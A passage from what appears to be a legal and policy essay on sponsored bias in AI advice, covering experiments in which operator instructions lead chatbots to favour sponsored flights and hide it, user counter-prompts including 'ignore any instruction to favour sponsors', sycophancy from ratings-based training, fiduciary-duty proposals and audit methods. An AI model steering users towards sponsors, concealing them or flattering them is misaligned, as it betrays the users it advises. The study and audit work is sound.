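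Wu and colleagues also examined what the models responded to. Let *c*ₛ be the price of the sponsored flight, *c*ₙ the price of the other, *w* the customer's wealth and *r* the site's commission rate. They model the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation as

*α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ,

where *α* is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, *β* the weight it gives to the customer's extra cost relative to her wealth, and *γ* the weight it gives to the site's commission. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

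When Maier and colleagues repeated this test on GPT-3.5, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. American brokers sold more of an annuity when it paid them more, but the size of the commission had little effect on this model's recommendations. A cap on commissions would therefore have little direct effect on the model's answers. If a cap worked, it would do so by giving the booking site less reason to write the instruction.

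### Whom the model works for

An operator can also influence a model by telling it whom it works for. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an experiment by Wadi and Ma (2026) that varied whom an AI shopping agent acted for. Their paper, listed in *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), is titled *Whom do AI agents work for? Role assignment induces sponsorship bias in LLM recommenders*. If the finding in the title is correct, a bank's assistant and a customer's own agent could give different advice about the same fund even if both ran on the same model.

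In a similar test with flights, Wu and colleagues told each model to act only for the customer, only for the booking company, or for both equally. Most models shifted in the expected direction, though many fell well short of full loyalty to either side. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended more sponsored flights under almost every version of the instructions, often over 90% even when told to serve only the customer. Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning, recommended far fewer whichever side it was told to serve. A customer who could read GPT-5.1's instructions, as buyers could in Erlei's laboratory market, would have trusted it to act for them while it was still recommending mostly sponsored flights.

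### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment on ten models that anyone can download and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. These results support the main finding, but the exact rate depends on which model is used to judge whether each reply recommended the sponsor. Different judging models put the rate at 47%, 65% and 71% for the same thousand replies.

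Maier and colleagues also report an *α* of 0.81 for GPT-3.5, against 0.86 in the original, but the two results are probably less close than they look. Wu and colleagues appear to give *α* as a rate between 0 and 1, while the replication gives it in log-odds, where 0.81 corresponds to about 69%.

Their first attempt had serious errors that the results did not show. In one case, the scoring model had access to the assistant's private reasoning as well as its reply, and it counted the word "sponsor" in that reasoning as disclosure to the customer. The rate of concealment therefore appeared to be only 3%. An inspector who made the same mistake would have approved a system that regularly hid its sponsors.

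The researchers then added one of four short requests to the customer's message. None was longer than thirty tokens, or about two dozen words.

| Customer's request | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
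| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Giving the model a new role was the weakest defence, and one model, gemma-4-E4B-it, still favoured sponsors as often as before. Asking for a table worked best. On GPT-4o, it reduced sponsored recommendations more than changing the site's own instructions to tell the model to serve only the customer, which cut them only from 45% to 26%.

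Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to make such requests is the strongest remedy they measured. They also expect comparison services to appear, as they did for air fares, and to limit how much sponsors can overcharge. But customers have to suspect a bias before they can guard against it, and fewer than a quarter of Salvi's readers noticed one when the chatbot was openly promoting a book. The tests also used mild instructions, and did not include a site that forbade comparison tables or a model trained to favor the sponsor.

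The requests were not tested on payday loans either, where the replication's results were worse than the original study's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o named a lender in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts include replies that warned against the lender, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were rare. Maier and colleagues doubt that someone considering a payday loan would shop around, and they see the developer's safety training as the only protection left.

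The best request worked partly because it told the model how to choose, as well as asking for a table. A customer can state a rule such as "the cheapest acceptable flight" in advance and check the model's choice against the prices in front of her. A saver can also ask for a table of fund charges, which might well expose a sponsor's expensive fund. But she has no such rule for deciding whether to give up a guaranteed pension, and if the model supplies the figures in the table, she has to trust those too.

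## Proposals to make AI developers fiduciaries

A saver who has to trust a chatbot's figures depends on the company behind it much as a beneficiary depends on a trustee. Several scholars therefore propose making the company a fiduciary. It could not then take money from a fund manager for recommending his fund, and the saver could challenge such a payment without proving that the recommendation was bad. The idea began as a proposal for companies that collect personal data. Legislators have since put it into bills about chatbots, though no American state appears to have enacted one.

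### Information fiduciaries

The best-known version of the idea comes from the law professor Jack Balkin's 2016 article, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*. Doctors, lawyers and accountants owe care, confidentiality and loyalty to their patients and clients. According to Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Balkin argued that companies such as Facebook, Google and Twitter should owe similar duties to their users. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, writing for his training company TeachPrivacy, credits an earlier article by Ian Kerr, published in 2001, with the idea. Solove also made the same case in a 2004 book.

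Balkin had a constitutional reason for comparing companies to fiduciaries such as lawyers. American courts may strike down limits on what a company does with information as restrictions on its speech. But a lawyer who sells a client's secrets cannot use free speech as a defense. Balkin reasoned that companies with similar power over people also have special duties, and that "the First Amendment permits somewhat greater regulation" of them as a result.

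Khan and Pozen doubted the comparison between social networks and doctors. Doctors are paid to treat their patients, whereas a social network makes money by tracking its users and selling advertisers access to them. They argued that a duty of loyalty would achieve little if it left this business model unchanged. They also feared that the fiduciary label would encourage "an enervating complacency" about the companies' power, and that legislators would give up on stronger regulation too soon.

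They also saw a conflict with company law. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company also had to put its users first, its directors would have competing loyalties. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, defends Balkin's model. It quotes their conclusion that the model could cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems, and even that only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders, undermining fiduciary law, or both. Piety agrees with them in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries* that the duties to users and shareholders conflict.

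The shareholder objection is fairly easy to answer because directors may not make money for shareholders by breaking the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, obeying it would be part of the directors' job. Listed companies already owe duties to both shareholders and clients. At Charles Schwab, for example, the directors owe duties to shareholders, and the company's robo-adviser owes a fiduciary duty to clients.

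The objection is stronger when a company's loyalty is voluntary. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 Delaware case, a shareholder complained that Meta's directors managed the company for its own value and ignored the effects on investors who also owned shares in other companies. The directors replied that Delaware law required them to manage it that way, and the court dismissed the claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such corporations must weigh other people's interests against those of shareholders. But Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance these interests, so users could not enforce that duty.

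Khan and Pozen's point about how companies make money is harder to answer. A chatbot company that earns its money from subscriptions has less reason than a social network to work against its users, but the difference shrinks once it sells advertising.

Balkin's proposal shaped academic debate but "never took hold in law", according to Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026). The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 is a partial exception. It requires certain intermediaries that handle people's data to act in those people's best interests, as Benthall and Shekman describe in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Marks thinks the proposal failed because social networks were a poor fit for fiduciary law. Someone scrolling through Facebook has not asked it to do anything in particular for her, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to choose her pension fund has delegated a decision,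 often to a product that its maker markets as an adviser.

### Lange's four steps

Lange's case for treating AI developers as fiduciaries begins with their discretion over matters that affect the user's welfare, such as how the assistant responds, what it remembers and when it intervenes. The user is vulnerable to those choices because she cannot inspect the training or the tests. Over months of use, she also comes to rely on the developer as she tells the assistant about her debts and family and adjusts it to suit her.

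To be a fiduciary, a developer that meets these conditions must also undertake to act in the user's interest. An employer has discretion over people who depend on him but is not their fiduciary, because he has not undertaken to act in their interest. Lange argues that a developer gives this undertaking through the product's design. An assistant that shows concern for a saver and invites her to confide in it presents itself as acting for her, and fiduciary law can hold the company to that undertaking even if its terms of service deny it.

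The undertaking is stronger if the product offers advice or companionship, invites personal disclosures and encourages long use. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant meets the test once someone has used it for months, set their own instructions for it and given it a lot of personal context.

A fiduciary duty that depends on long reliance may not protect a person who consults a chatbot only once, on the day she retires, even though she is making her largest decision. The American five-part test for pension advisers can leave the same gap.

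Once the duty exists, Lange divides it into four parts.

| Duty | What it governs | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Whose interests the developer serves | Training an assistant to agree with users because agreement keeps them subscribing |
| Care | What the developer takes the trouble to find out | Never checking whether long conversations are feeding some users' delusions |
| Candour | What the developer tells users | Changing a companion's personality without notice |
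| Good faith | The grounds on which the developer changes the system | Overriding users' own settings to impose its view of how they should use the product |

A developer breaches the duty of care if it could have detected a pattern of harm and did not look, even if it could not have prevented the harm. It also may not design a system so that it cannot detect such patterns and then cite users' privacy, unless privacy was the real reason for the design. This would close a loophole that the Schwab settlement left open.

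Lange draws on fiduciary law to propose that a developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't affect the developer's judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. The SEC's abandoned proposal for investment software also required firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts. A chatbot company could eliminate the conflict created by sponsored answers by refusing sponsors' money. Lange recommends that the company neutralise its interest in keeping users engaged by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour. The company would also have the assistant's training independently reviewed, record the reasons for each decision and name the people responsible.

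### Training for approval as a conflict of interest

Lange's most distinctive claim is that the way a company trains its assistant can breach the duty of loyalty, even if nobody pays for a recommendation and no user is harmed. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture she profits from. She breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because her own interest affected the decision.

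He argues that loyalty requires a developer to train on signals that track real benefit to users. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows that the ratings reward bad answers but keeps using them because fixing the problem would drive users away. Training on engagement measures that the company ties to keeping customers or earning money is a conflict of interest from the start.

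A simple example shows why ratings are least reliable for advice that people cannot check. Suppose a rater gives each answer the score

*vq* + *a*,

where *q* is the answer's quality, *a* is how agreeable it is and *v* is how well the rater can judge quality, from 0 to 1. An honest answer has a *q* of 8 and an *a* of 2. A flattering one has a *q* of 5 and an *a* of 4. The honest answer wins only if 8*v* + 2 is greater than 5*v* + 4, which means that *v* has to exceed two-thirds. A programmer who can run the code may well clear that bar. Someone rating pension advice probably does not, so training on her ratings would favour the flattering answer.

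Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, whose work Lange cites, found evidence of this in 2023. They tested five AI assistants and found that they often gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it. They also analysed about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, and agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People usually chose a truthful correction over a well-written flattering reply, but less reliably when the user's mistake was harder to spot.

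The problem has persisted in newer models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. By Lange's test this looks like a lapse of care, since OpenAI corrected it quickly. If OpenAI had kept the update because people were spending more time with it, that would have been disloyal. An outsider would need to see the company's internal discussions to distinguish carelessness from disloyalty.

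Lange argues that this conflict is harder to neutralise than an ordinary one, because a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice she gives, whereas a developer may train its model partly to increase engagement. This contrast is too sharp, because the Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves believed in them, so their bias was not separate from their advice either. Some of the conflict in AI is also easier to separate than Lange suggests. A company that trains a model on experts' judgments but uses engagement figures to choose between finished versions could stop using those figures without changing the training.

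His argument about warnings is stronger. A developer might warn new users that the assistant tends to agree with them, but they will forget the warning or assume that the assistant's agreement is sincere this time. Candour therefore requires the assistant itself to be frank in each conversation.

### When a chatbot's own words create the duty

Lange's duties are standards for how a company should organise itself, and he leaves legal remedies to others. Marks thinks courts could impose fiduciary duties on AI companies without new legislation, because judges have long decided case by case whether a new kind of relationship is fiduciary. They would look at how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how users actually rely on it.

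Marks gives the most weight to what the system itself says. Unlike an ordinary product, a chatbot can make promises that its maker did not. The Character.AI character "Emilie", for example, claimed to be a doctor, a role that normally carries fiduciary duties. On Marks's approach, such a claim could help create a duty for the company that deployed the chatbot. The company's duties would cover only what the system had in effect taken on, and the company would not become the user's doctor. The duty of loyalty would bar the company from taking kickbacks or exploiting users' emotional dependence, and the company could not disclaim that duty in its standard terms of service.

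This would protect the woman who asks only one question, if the chatbot presented itself as her adviser. But a model's wording varies between conversations, so one saver might be owed loyalty because the chatbot offered to act as her planner, while another who received the same biased recommendation without the offer would not. Companies could also train their models to deny being advisers but still give the same advice. The case for a duty is weakest at the far end of Marks's range, where users attribute to a system an authority it never claimed.

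Marks places the duty on the deployer, whereas Lange would give part of it to whoever decides how the model is trained. If a bank's chatbot favours one fund because of how another company trained the model, Marks's rule would apply to the bank first. Liability might extend further under an older doctrine that Solove describes, in which anyone who knowingly helps a fiduciary betray a client can also be liable. In 1965 an American court applied this doctrine to an insurer that had induced a doctor to breach a patient's confidence. It could also make a fund manager liable for paying for a biased answer, or a developer liable for knowingly supplying one.

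### AI agents that buy for their users

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) starts from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user got what she asked for within her limit and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

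AI developers commonly aim to make their models helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai point out that the purchase at $450 could pass as all three, and they want developers to train for loyalty as well. Their account also covers bias that nobody paid for. If the agent chose the more expensive seller because its training had led it to favor animal welfare and that seller had publicly committed to it, the developer's values would have overridden the user's instructions at her expense.

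Riedl and Desai accept that the analogy has limits, since software, unlike a human agent, neither agrees to the job nor fears a lawsuit. They expect good industry practice to provide some of the protection, because courts may be more lenient with companies that adopt it. eBay, for example, defeated a claim by the jeweller Tiffany over counterfeit goods partly because it already spent heavily on removing them. The $25 difference in their example is also easy to prove from the agent's records, whereas for a choice between two pension funds there may be no cheaper identical product to compare.

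Benthall and Shekman write for engineers and auditors who already know that a fiduciary duty applies. Under their procedure, designers first identify the context in which the system works, and then whom it serves. A bank's pension chatbot, for example, would serve the saver, not the fund managers. The designers next assess the user's best interests, and combine the interests of different users where they conflict. Loyalty then means aligning the system with those interests, and care means following the field's accepted practices. A trustee, for instance, has to invest as modern portfolio theory recommends, even if his own hunches differ.

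The third stage is the weak one, because Benthall and Shekman allow the system to learn what its users' best interests are. If it learns them from ratings by people who cannot judge the advice, flattery will again count as loyalty, and an auditor who tests the system against that definition of loyalty will pass it.

### North Carolina's duty of loyalty

The clearest legislative attempt is North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, which Senator Burgin filed in March 2025. The bill's text, *AI Chatbots* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2025), bars companies from processing data or designing chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests". A trusting party is, roughly, any user who gives the company personal information. The wording closely follows a duty of loyalty that the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog had proposed for companies that collect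 data.

Because of that origin, the bill's definition of best interests suits a social network better than an adviser. It covers the interests affected when a user entrusts a company with "data, labor, or attention". A more specific clause forbids companies from influencing users towards results "against the best interests" of those users. This clause would plainly cover a chatbot that steered people into payday loans. It may not cover one that recommends the worse of two decent pension funds, because either fund may leave the saver better off than she was.

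The state's attorney general could sue, and so could any person who suffers "injury in fact". That person could recover their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. The two-year time limit starts only when the person discovers the violation or reasonably should have, and no contract can waive their rights. Both rules suit advice that people cannot check, but the person still has to establish an injury, which users of such advice seldom notice.

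The bill was still in committee in March 2026, according to Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026). Burgin introduced the same duty again in May, in North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026). Another senator tried to add the duty to a bill on children's social media accounts, but the Senate set the proposal aside (North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026)). State legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Senate Bill 624 is the only one labeled "Duty of Loyalty" in a list of dozens of such bills that the consumer group Public Citizen last updated in May.

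### A product liability bill that reaches paid answers

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law that three advocacy groups offer to state legislators, treats chatbots as products and does not mention loyalty. A provider would have a duty "to ensure that the use of its chatbot does not cause injury", and would be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. The duty would therefore cover honest mistakes as well as disloyalty. But product liability law mostly concerns physical harm and damaged property, so a court might not count a pension reduced by bad advice as an injury.

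The bill's privacy rules may protect the saver more. They would bar a provider from processing a user's chats to decide which product to advertise to her. The bill defines an advertisement as any statement that promotes a product for payment, and processing as any operation on the data. A chatbot that reads her question and promotes a sponsor's fund in its answer would seem to break this rule. OpenAI's practice of choosing ads by the topic of the conversation would seem to break it too.

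A user could sue for $5,000 per violation or her actual loss, whichever is greater, and the violation itself would count as her injury. The attorney general, a district attorney or a municipality could also sue. Like a commission ban, the rule depends on whether money changed hands, so nobody has to judge the quality of the advice. The rule would probably not cover a bank whose chatbot promotes the bank's own funds, because no outside brand pays the bank. Australia's ban similarly failed to cover advice firms that belonged to the companies whose products they sold.

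New Jersey bill A5607 follows this model. Legislators introduced it on 5 October 2026, and it was still before an Assembly committee in mid-November (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*).

### What states have enacted

The laws that states have passed are narrower. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared the laws of twelve states in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. All require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Most add protections for minors, such as measures against emotional manipulation, and several forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. A general duty of loyalty is not a common requirement. California's law lets injured individuals sue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

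New York has probably come closest to a rule against sycophancy. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 restricts twelve kinds of chatbot feature, including flattery, for users under 18. Brinsa (2026) argues in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the law can apply to general-purpose assistants, and that companies must treat every user as a child until they establish that the user is an adult. If he is right, the law will also benefit some adults.

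### Developers' published promises

Developers have published their own rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Riedl and Desai describe the February 2025 version, which sets out a chain of command in which the model should follow the platform's rules first, then the instructions of the company that built the product, and then the user's. In one of its examples, an assistant that represents a seller declines to discuss a competitor's product. That is reasonable in a shop's own chatbot, but Riedl and Desai argue that the same order of priority would be disloyal in an agent that claims to shop for the user. Under the Model Spec, the model should also not flatter users or steer them in pursuit of an agenda of its own.

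Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Under it, companies that build on Claude may restrict what the model does but may not turn it against its users. The constitution also says Claude should not flatter people or encourage unhealthy reliance, and should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing or advising people, apart from weighing the harm its conduct could cause the company. These rules are close to a duty of loyalty in substance, but Anthropic wrote them and can change them.

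Whether anyone could enforce these promises is unsettled. The Federal Trade Commission can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Consumers cannot sue under the federal statute, but they can sue under similar laws in most states. Courts do not appear to have applied either kind of law to a Model Spec or a constitution. A company would reply that such a document describes the company's aims, and that every model sometimes falls short of them.

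Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI will not accept money to influence ChatGPT's answers is much more exposed to enforcement. It concerns the company's own conduct, so a regulator could check it against the company's accounts and, if it were false, bring a case like the one against Schwab. This gives a cautious company a reason to publish aspirations rather than definite promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for legal duties instead of voluntary commitments, though it is mainly about children's safety.

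### Whose interest the duty would protect

A loyal adviser has to decide what to do when a client wants something that is bad for her. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) discusses a user who asks about the best vape. He would let the assistant explain the options and the risks, and would have it refuse only in cases of serious harm or crime. He concedes that the line is hard to draw.

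Lange's duty of good faith makes this harder still. He imagines a developer that revises its assistant to push back more often, announces the change and expects to lose business. He thinks this breaches good faith because the users never authorised the developer's view of what was good for them. But people who liked the old version may see little difference between that change and one that removes flattery out of loyalty to them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many users found warm, and restored it for paying customers within days after protests. Lange would allow a change that corrects a conflict of interest or a pattern of harm. The developer would still decide whether its users were being flattered or simply enjoyed talking to the assistant, and he suggests that outsiders review such judgments.

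### Free speech, cost and false reassurance

Balkin's constitutional argument is less secure for chatbots than for personal data, because a duty to give loyal advice affects what the chatbot can say. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register as an adviser, because he sent the same views to every subscriber and had no personal relationship with them. A chatbot that tailors its answer to one saver's pension is less like a newsletter. But in 2018 the Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection. A rule against developers taking money from fund managers is constitutionally safer than a rule about the content of answers, because it regulates a payment.

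A fiduciary duty would impose costs differently on chatbot companies than on human advisers, because one more conversation costs a company very little, while each new client is expensive for an adviser to take on. If a hidden sponsorship injured a million users in North Carolina, damages of $1,000 each would total $1 billion, which would strongly deter companies from taking payment to influence answers. But liability could still restrict access to advice, because a company worried about borderline cases might stop its chatbot from discussing pensions at all. People who rely on free advice would lose the most. The risk is smaller under a duty confined to loyalty, because a company could avoid liability by refusing payments and would not have to guarantee that every answer was right.

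A more serious danger is that users who are told a chatbot is their fiduciary may follow its advice with less thought. Fiduciary duty improved American brokers' advice on annuities mainly by making bad advice costly for them. Without that cost, calling a chatbot a fiduciary would raise users' trust but not improve the advice. Erickson relies partly on disclosure, and would have an assistant reveal, for example, that payday lenders had funded its maker. The experiments with coin jars and lotteries suggest that such disclosure would protect users much less than removing the funding.

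### Models that users run themselves

When someone runs a downloaded model on her own computer, the original developer cannot monitor her conversations, warn her of changes or correct the model, so it cannot fulfil most of Lange's duties of care and candour. The duty of loyalty in training can still apply, because the developer chose what to reward before releasing the model.

The bills differ in how they treat models that users download and run themselves. North Carolina's bill covers companies that provide "chatbot services", and a downloaded file is probably not a service. The People-First bill covers anyone "creating, distributing, or otherwise making available" a chatbot, and makes the provider liable for injuries even to people it never dealt with. It might cover the developer of a downloadable model, if a court accepted that the model was itself a chatbot. A volunteer who adapted the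 model and gave it away could then be liable on the same terms as a large company. A user who runs the model herself does gain one protection, because the developer cannot later add a sponsor to her copy.

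## How disloyal AI advice could be proved

A duty of loyalty gives an AI company a reason to refuse a sponsor's money only if the company expects to lose more by taking it than it gains. Let *G* be what the company earns by steering one customer towards the sponsor, *p* the chance that someone proves it, and *L* what the company then loses, including any gain it has to repay. The duty deters when

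*pL* > *G*.

If steering a customer earns $20 and the chance of proof is 2%, the loss from being caught has to exceed $1,000 per steered customer ($20 ÷ 0.02) to deter it.

Penalties for human advisers are seldom so large. The no-profit rule only takes back the gain, and Schwab paid about four times the gains it had to return. Legislators could set much higher penalties, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, and judges may refuse to impose a fine of fifty times the gain. The alternative is to make proof more likely. If the chance of proof were 50%, a loss of just over $40 would be enough to deter disloyal advice.

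### Mystery shoppers at financial advisers

Investigators can test human advisers by sending people who pose as clients. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) did this in *The Market for Financial Advice*, using trained shoppers in and around Boston. The shoppers made more than 250 visits and asked how to invest retirement savings held outside a workplace plan (Schoar, 2015, *Middle Class Economics Forum*). Some presented mistaken ideas, such as chasing funds that had recently done well or keeping their savings in their employer's shares. Others already had a diversified portfolio of cheap index funds.

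The researchers chose the portfolios partly for how they would affect the adviser's income. A returns-chasing portfolio suited the adviser, while company shares and index funds did not. Advising a client to sell company shares could benefit both client and adviser, since a portfolio in one company is risky. Moving a client out of cheap index funds mostly benefits the adviser, so the visits with index-fund portfolios were the clearest test of loyalty.

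The advisers pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even when the shopper's portfolio was sound. They encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of sessions and strongly promoted active funds in half. They often reinforced shoppers' mistakes that helped them sell, and usually played down fees if they mentioned them at all. Schoar reports that advisers with a fiduciary duty gave better and less biased advice than brokers. This fits the annuity study, although the difference may arise because different kinds of people choose the two jobs.

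The study is stronger evidence of bad advice than of disloyalty. The researchers varied the client's portfolio but not the adviser's pay, and an adviser who sincerely believed in active funds, as the Canadian advisers did, would have failed the same way. To isolate the effect of pay, a shopper would have to visit the same adviser twice, once with the commission and once without, and the adviser might well remember her. This test is easier to run on an AI system, because it can start each conversation afresh and its operator can remove the sponsor.

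### The same question with and without the sponsor

In a paired test of an AI system, investigators write a request, such as a saver's question about which of several pension funds to choose. They send it many times to the system that customers use, and the same number of times to a copy without the sponsor's influence. They then compare how often each version recommends the sponsor's fund.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the model version, the wording and the customer's apparent location. If the system searches the web, the questions should also be sent at nearly the same time. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same company's AI system by sending each question to both, typically within a fifth of a second, so that changes in search results were unlikely to explain a difference in the answers. Investigators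 who can set up the sponsorship themselves should also pick the sponsor at random, as Wu and colleagues did with airlines.

A single answer is very weak evidence because these systems answer the same question differently each time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each. When two ChatGPT answers to the same question both recommended products, on average only 18% of all the products they named appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher because the count treated different names for the same phone as different products. Two ChatGPT answers differed about as much as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overview did.

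Suppose a system recommends a fund 22% of the time without sponsorship and 30% of the time with it. A saver who receives that recommendation once learns very little about whether the fund is sponsored, because the recommendation is only 0.30 ÷ 0.22 = 1.36 times as likely with sponsorship as without it. If she first put the chance of sponsorship at 50%, she should now put it at about 58%.

### How many answers a test needs

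Investigators can work out in advance how many answers they need. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two recommendation rates, the number in each arm of the test is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a system with no bias has a one-in-twenty chance of failing the test. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 22% and 30%,

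*n* = 7.84 × (0.1716 + 0.2100) ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 470.

A smaller bias takes many more answers to detect. Telling a rate of 22% from one of 26% requires about 1,800 answers in each arm. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer. That is more than enough to detect bias in a model that recommends the sponsor 83% of the time, but 100 answers in each arm would reveal a rise from 22% to 30% only about a quarter of the time.

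A comparison can also reveal steering that customers do not notice. When Salvi and colleagues told a chatbot to hide its persuasion, few readers noticed any bias, but a comparison with the search page would need about 100 people in each group to detect the effect.

Investigators can match the answers in pairs and look only at the pairs that disagree. Maier and colleagues did this to test whether asking for a neutral table reduced sponsored recommendations. In 465 of 1,000 pairs, only the ordinary request produced a sponsored recommendation, and in 6 pairs only the request for a table did. If asking for a table had made no difference, the 471 disagreements should have split about evenly.

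Investigators also need a reliable way to score the answers. In an early run by Maier and colleagues, the scoring model used up its word limit on private reasoning and returned no verdict. The software recorded these replies as "unclear", so the sponsored rate came out at 4.7% instead of around 65%. Investigators should keep the raw answers and the scoring code so others can repeat the count.

Smaller scoring errors mostly make a real bias harder to detect rather than create a false one, provided the scorer doesn't know which answers had a sponsor. Suppose the scorer catches 80% of sponsored recommendations and wrongly counts 10% of the others. True rates of 22% and 30% then appear as 25.4% and 31%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 5.6, so the test needs about 1,000 answers in each arm instead of 470.

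### From a percentage to a penalty

A statistical result shows that the company steered customers, but not which ones. Suppose a million savers ask the question, and the true rate at which the system recommends the sponsor's fund is 30%, compared with 22% without steering. Of the 300,000 savers who receive the recommendation, 220,000 would have received it anyway. The company steered the other 80,000 and, at $20 each, gained $1.6 million. A penalty of $1,000 for each person steered would come to $80 million.

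For any one of the 300,000, the chance that the sponsorship caused the recommendation is only about 27% (80,000 ÷ 300,000). Civil courts normally require a claimant to show that her version is more likely than not to be true, so she could lose her claim for compensation even after the test had proved the bias. A regulator that can seek a penalty for the total avoids this problem, as does a claim under the no-profit rule, which requires no proof of loss.

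Setting the penalty also requires a more precise estimate than finding bias does. With 470 answers in each arm, a measured gap of 8 points has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the number of steered savers could be anywhere from 24,000 to 136,000. Collecting 10,000 answers in each arm would cut the margin to about 1.2 points.

### Testing the product that people use

OpenAI (2026) states that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compares the official positions of the main AI services, finds that clearly labelled sponsored units are the common pattern. A paired test could check OpenAI's claim by comparing ChatGPT's answers with and without advertisers, but outsiders can collect only the first set of answers because they cannot remove the advertisers.

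SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* illustrates how hard it is to prove that advice is disloyal. The company, which sells search marketing software, examined about 50,000 commercial queries. Search Engine Land reports that advertisers' brands appeared in 4.44% of the answers above their ads, and concludes that buying an ad does not seem to make a brand much more likely to appear. The low figure is encouraging, but interpreting it requires knowing how often the same brands appeared when they were not advertising. If that rate was also 4.4%, OpenAI has kept its promise, but if it was 2%, advertising may have doubled their mentions.

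Outsiders could compare ChatGPT's free plan with its more expensive, ad-free plans, but the plans may also use different models. A regulator could get a more reliable result by ordering the company to test the free plan's model without ads, under supervision. The regulator could also persuade an advertiser to switch its campaign on and off in randomly chosen weeks.

Testers often use a company's API, the connection it provides for software developers, because it is easier to control. But the API may behave differently from the product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's consumer version and its API, and found that the two shared on average only 12% of the websites they cited. In 61% of cases they shared none. The researchers could not establish why, since the underlying models may have differed. A test that finds no disloyal advice through the API is therefore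 weak evidence about the advice that customers get.

European law may give investigators better access. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must therefore undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, though the designation does not itself require a paired test.

### Records that a duty could require

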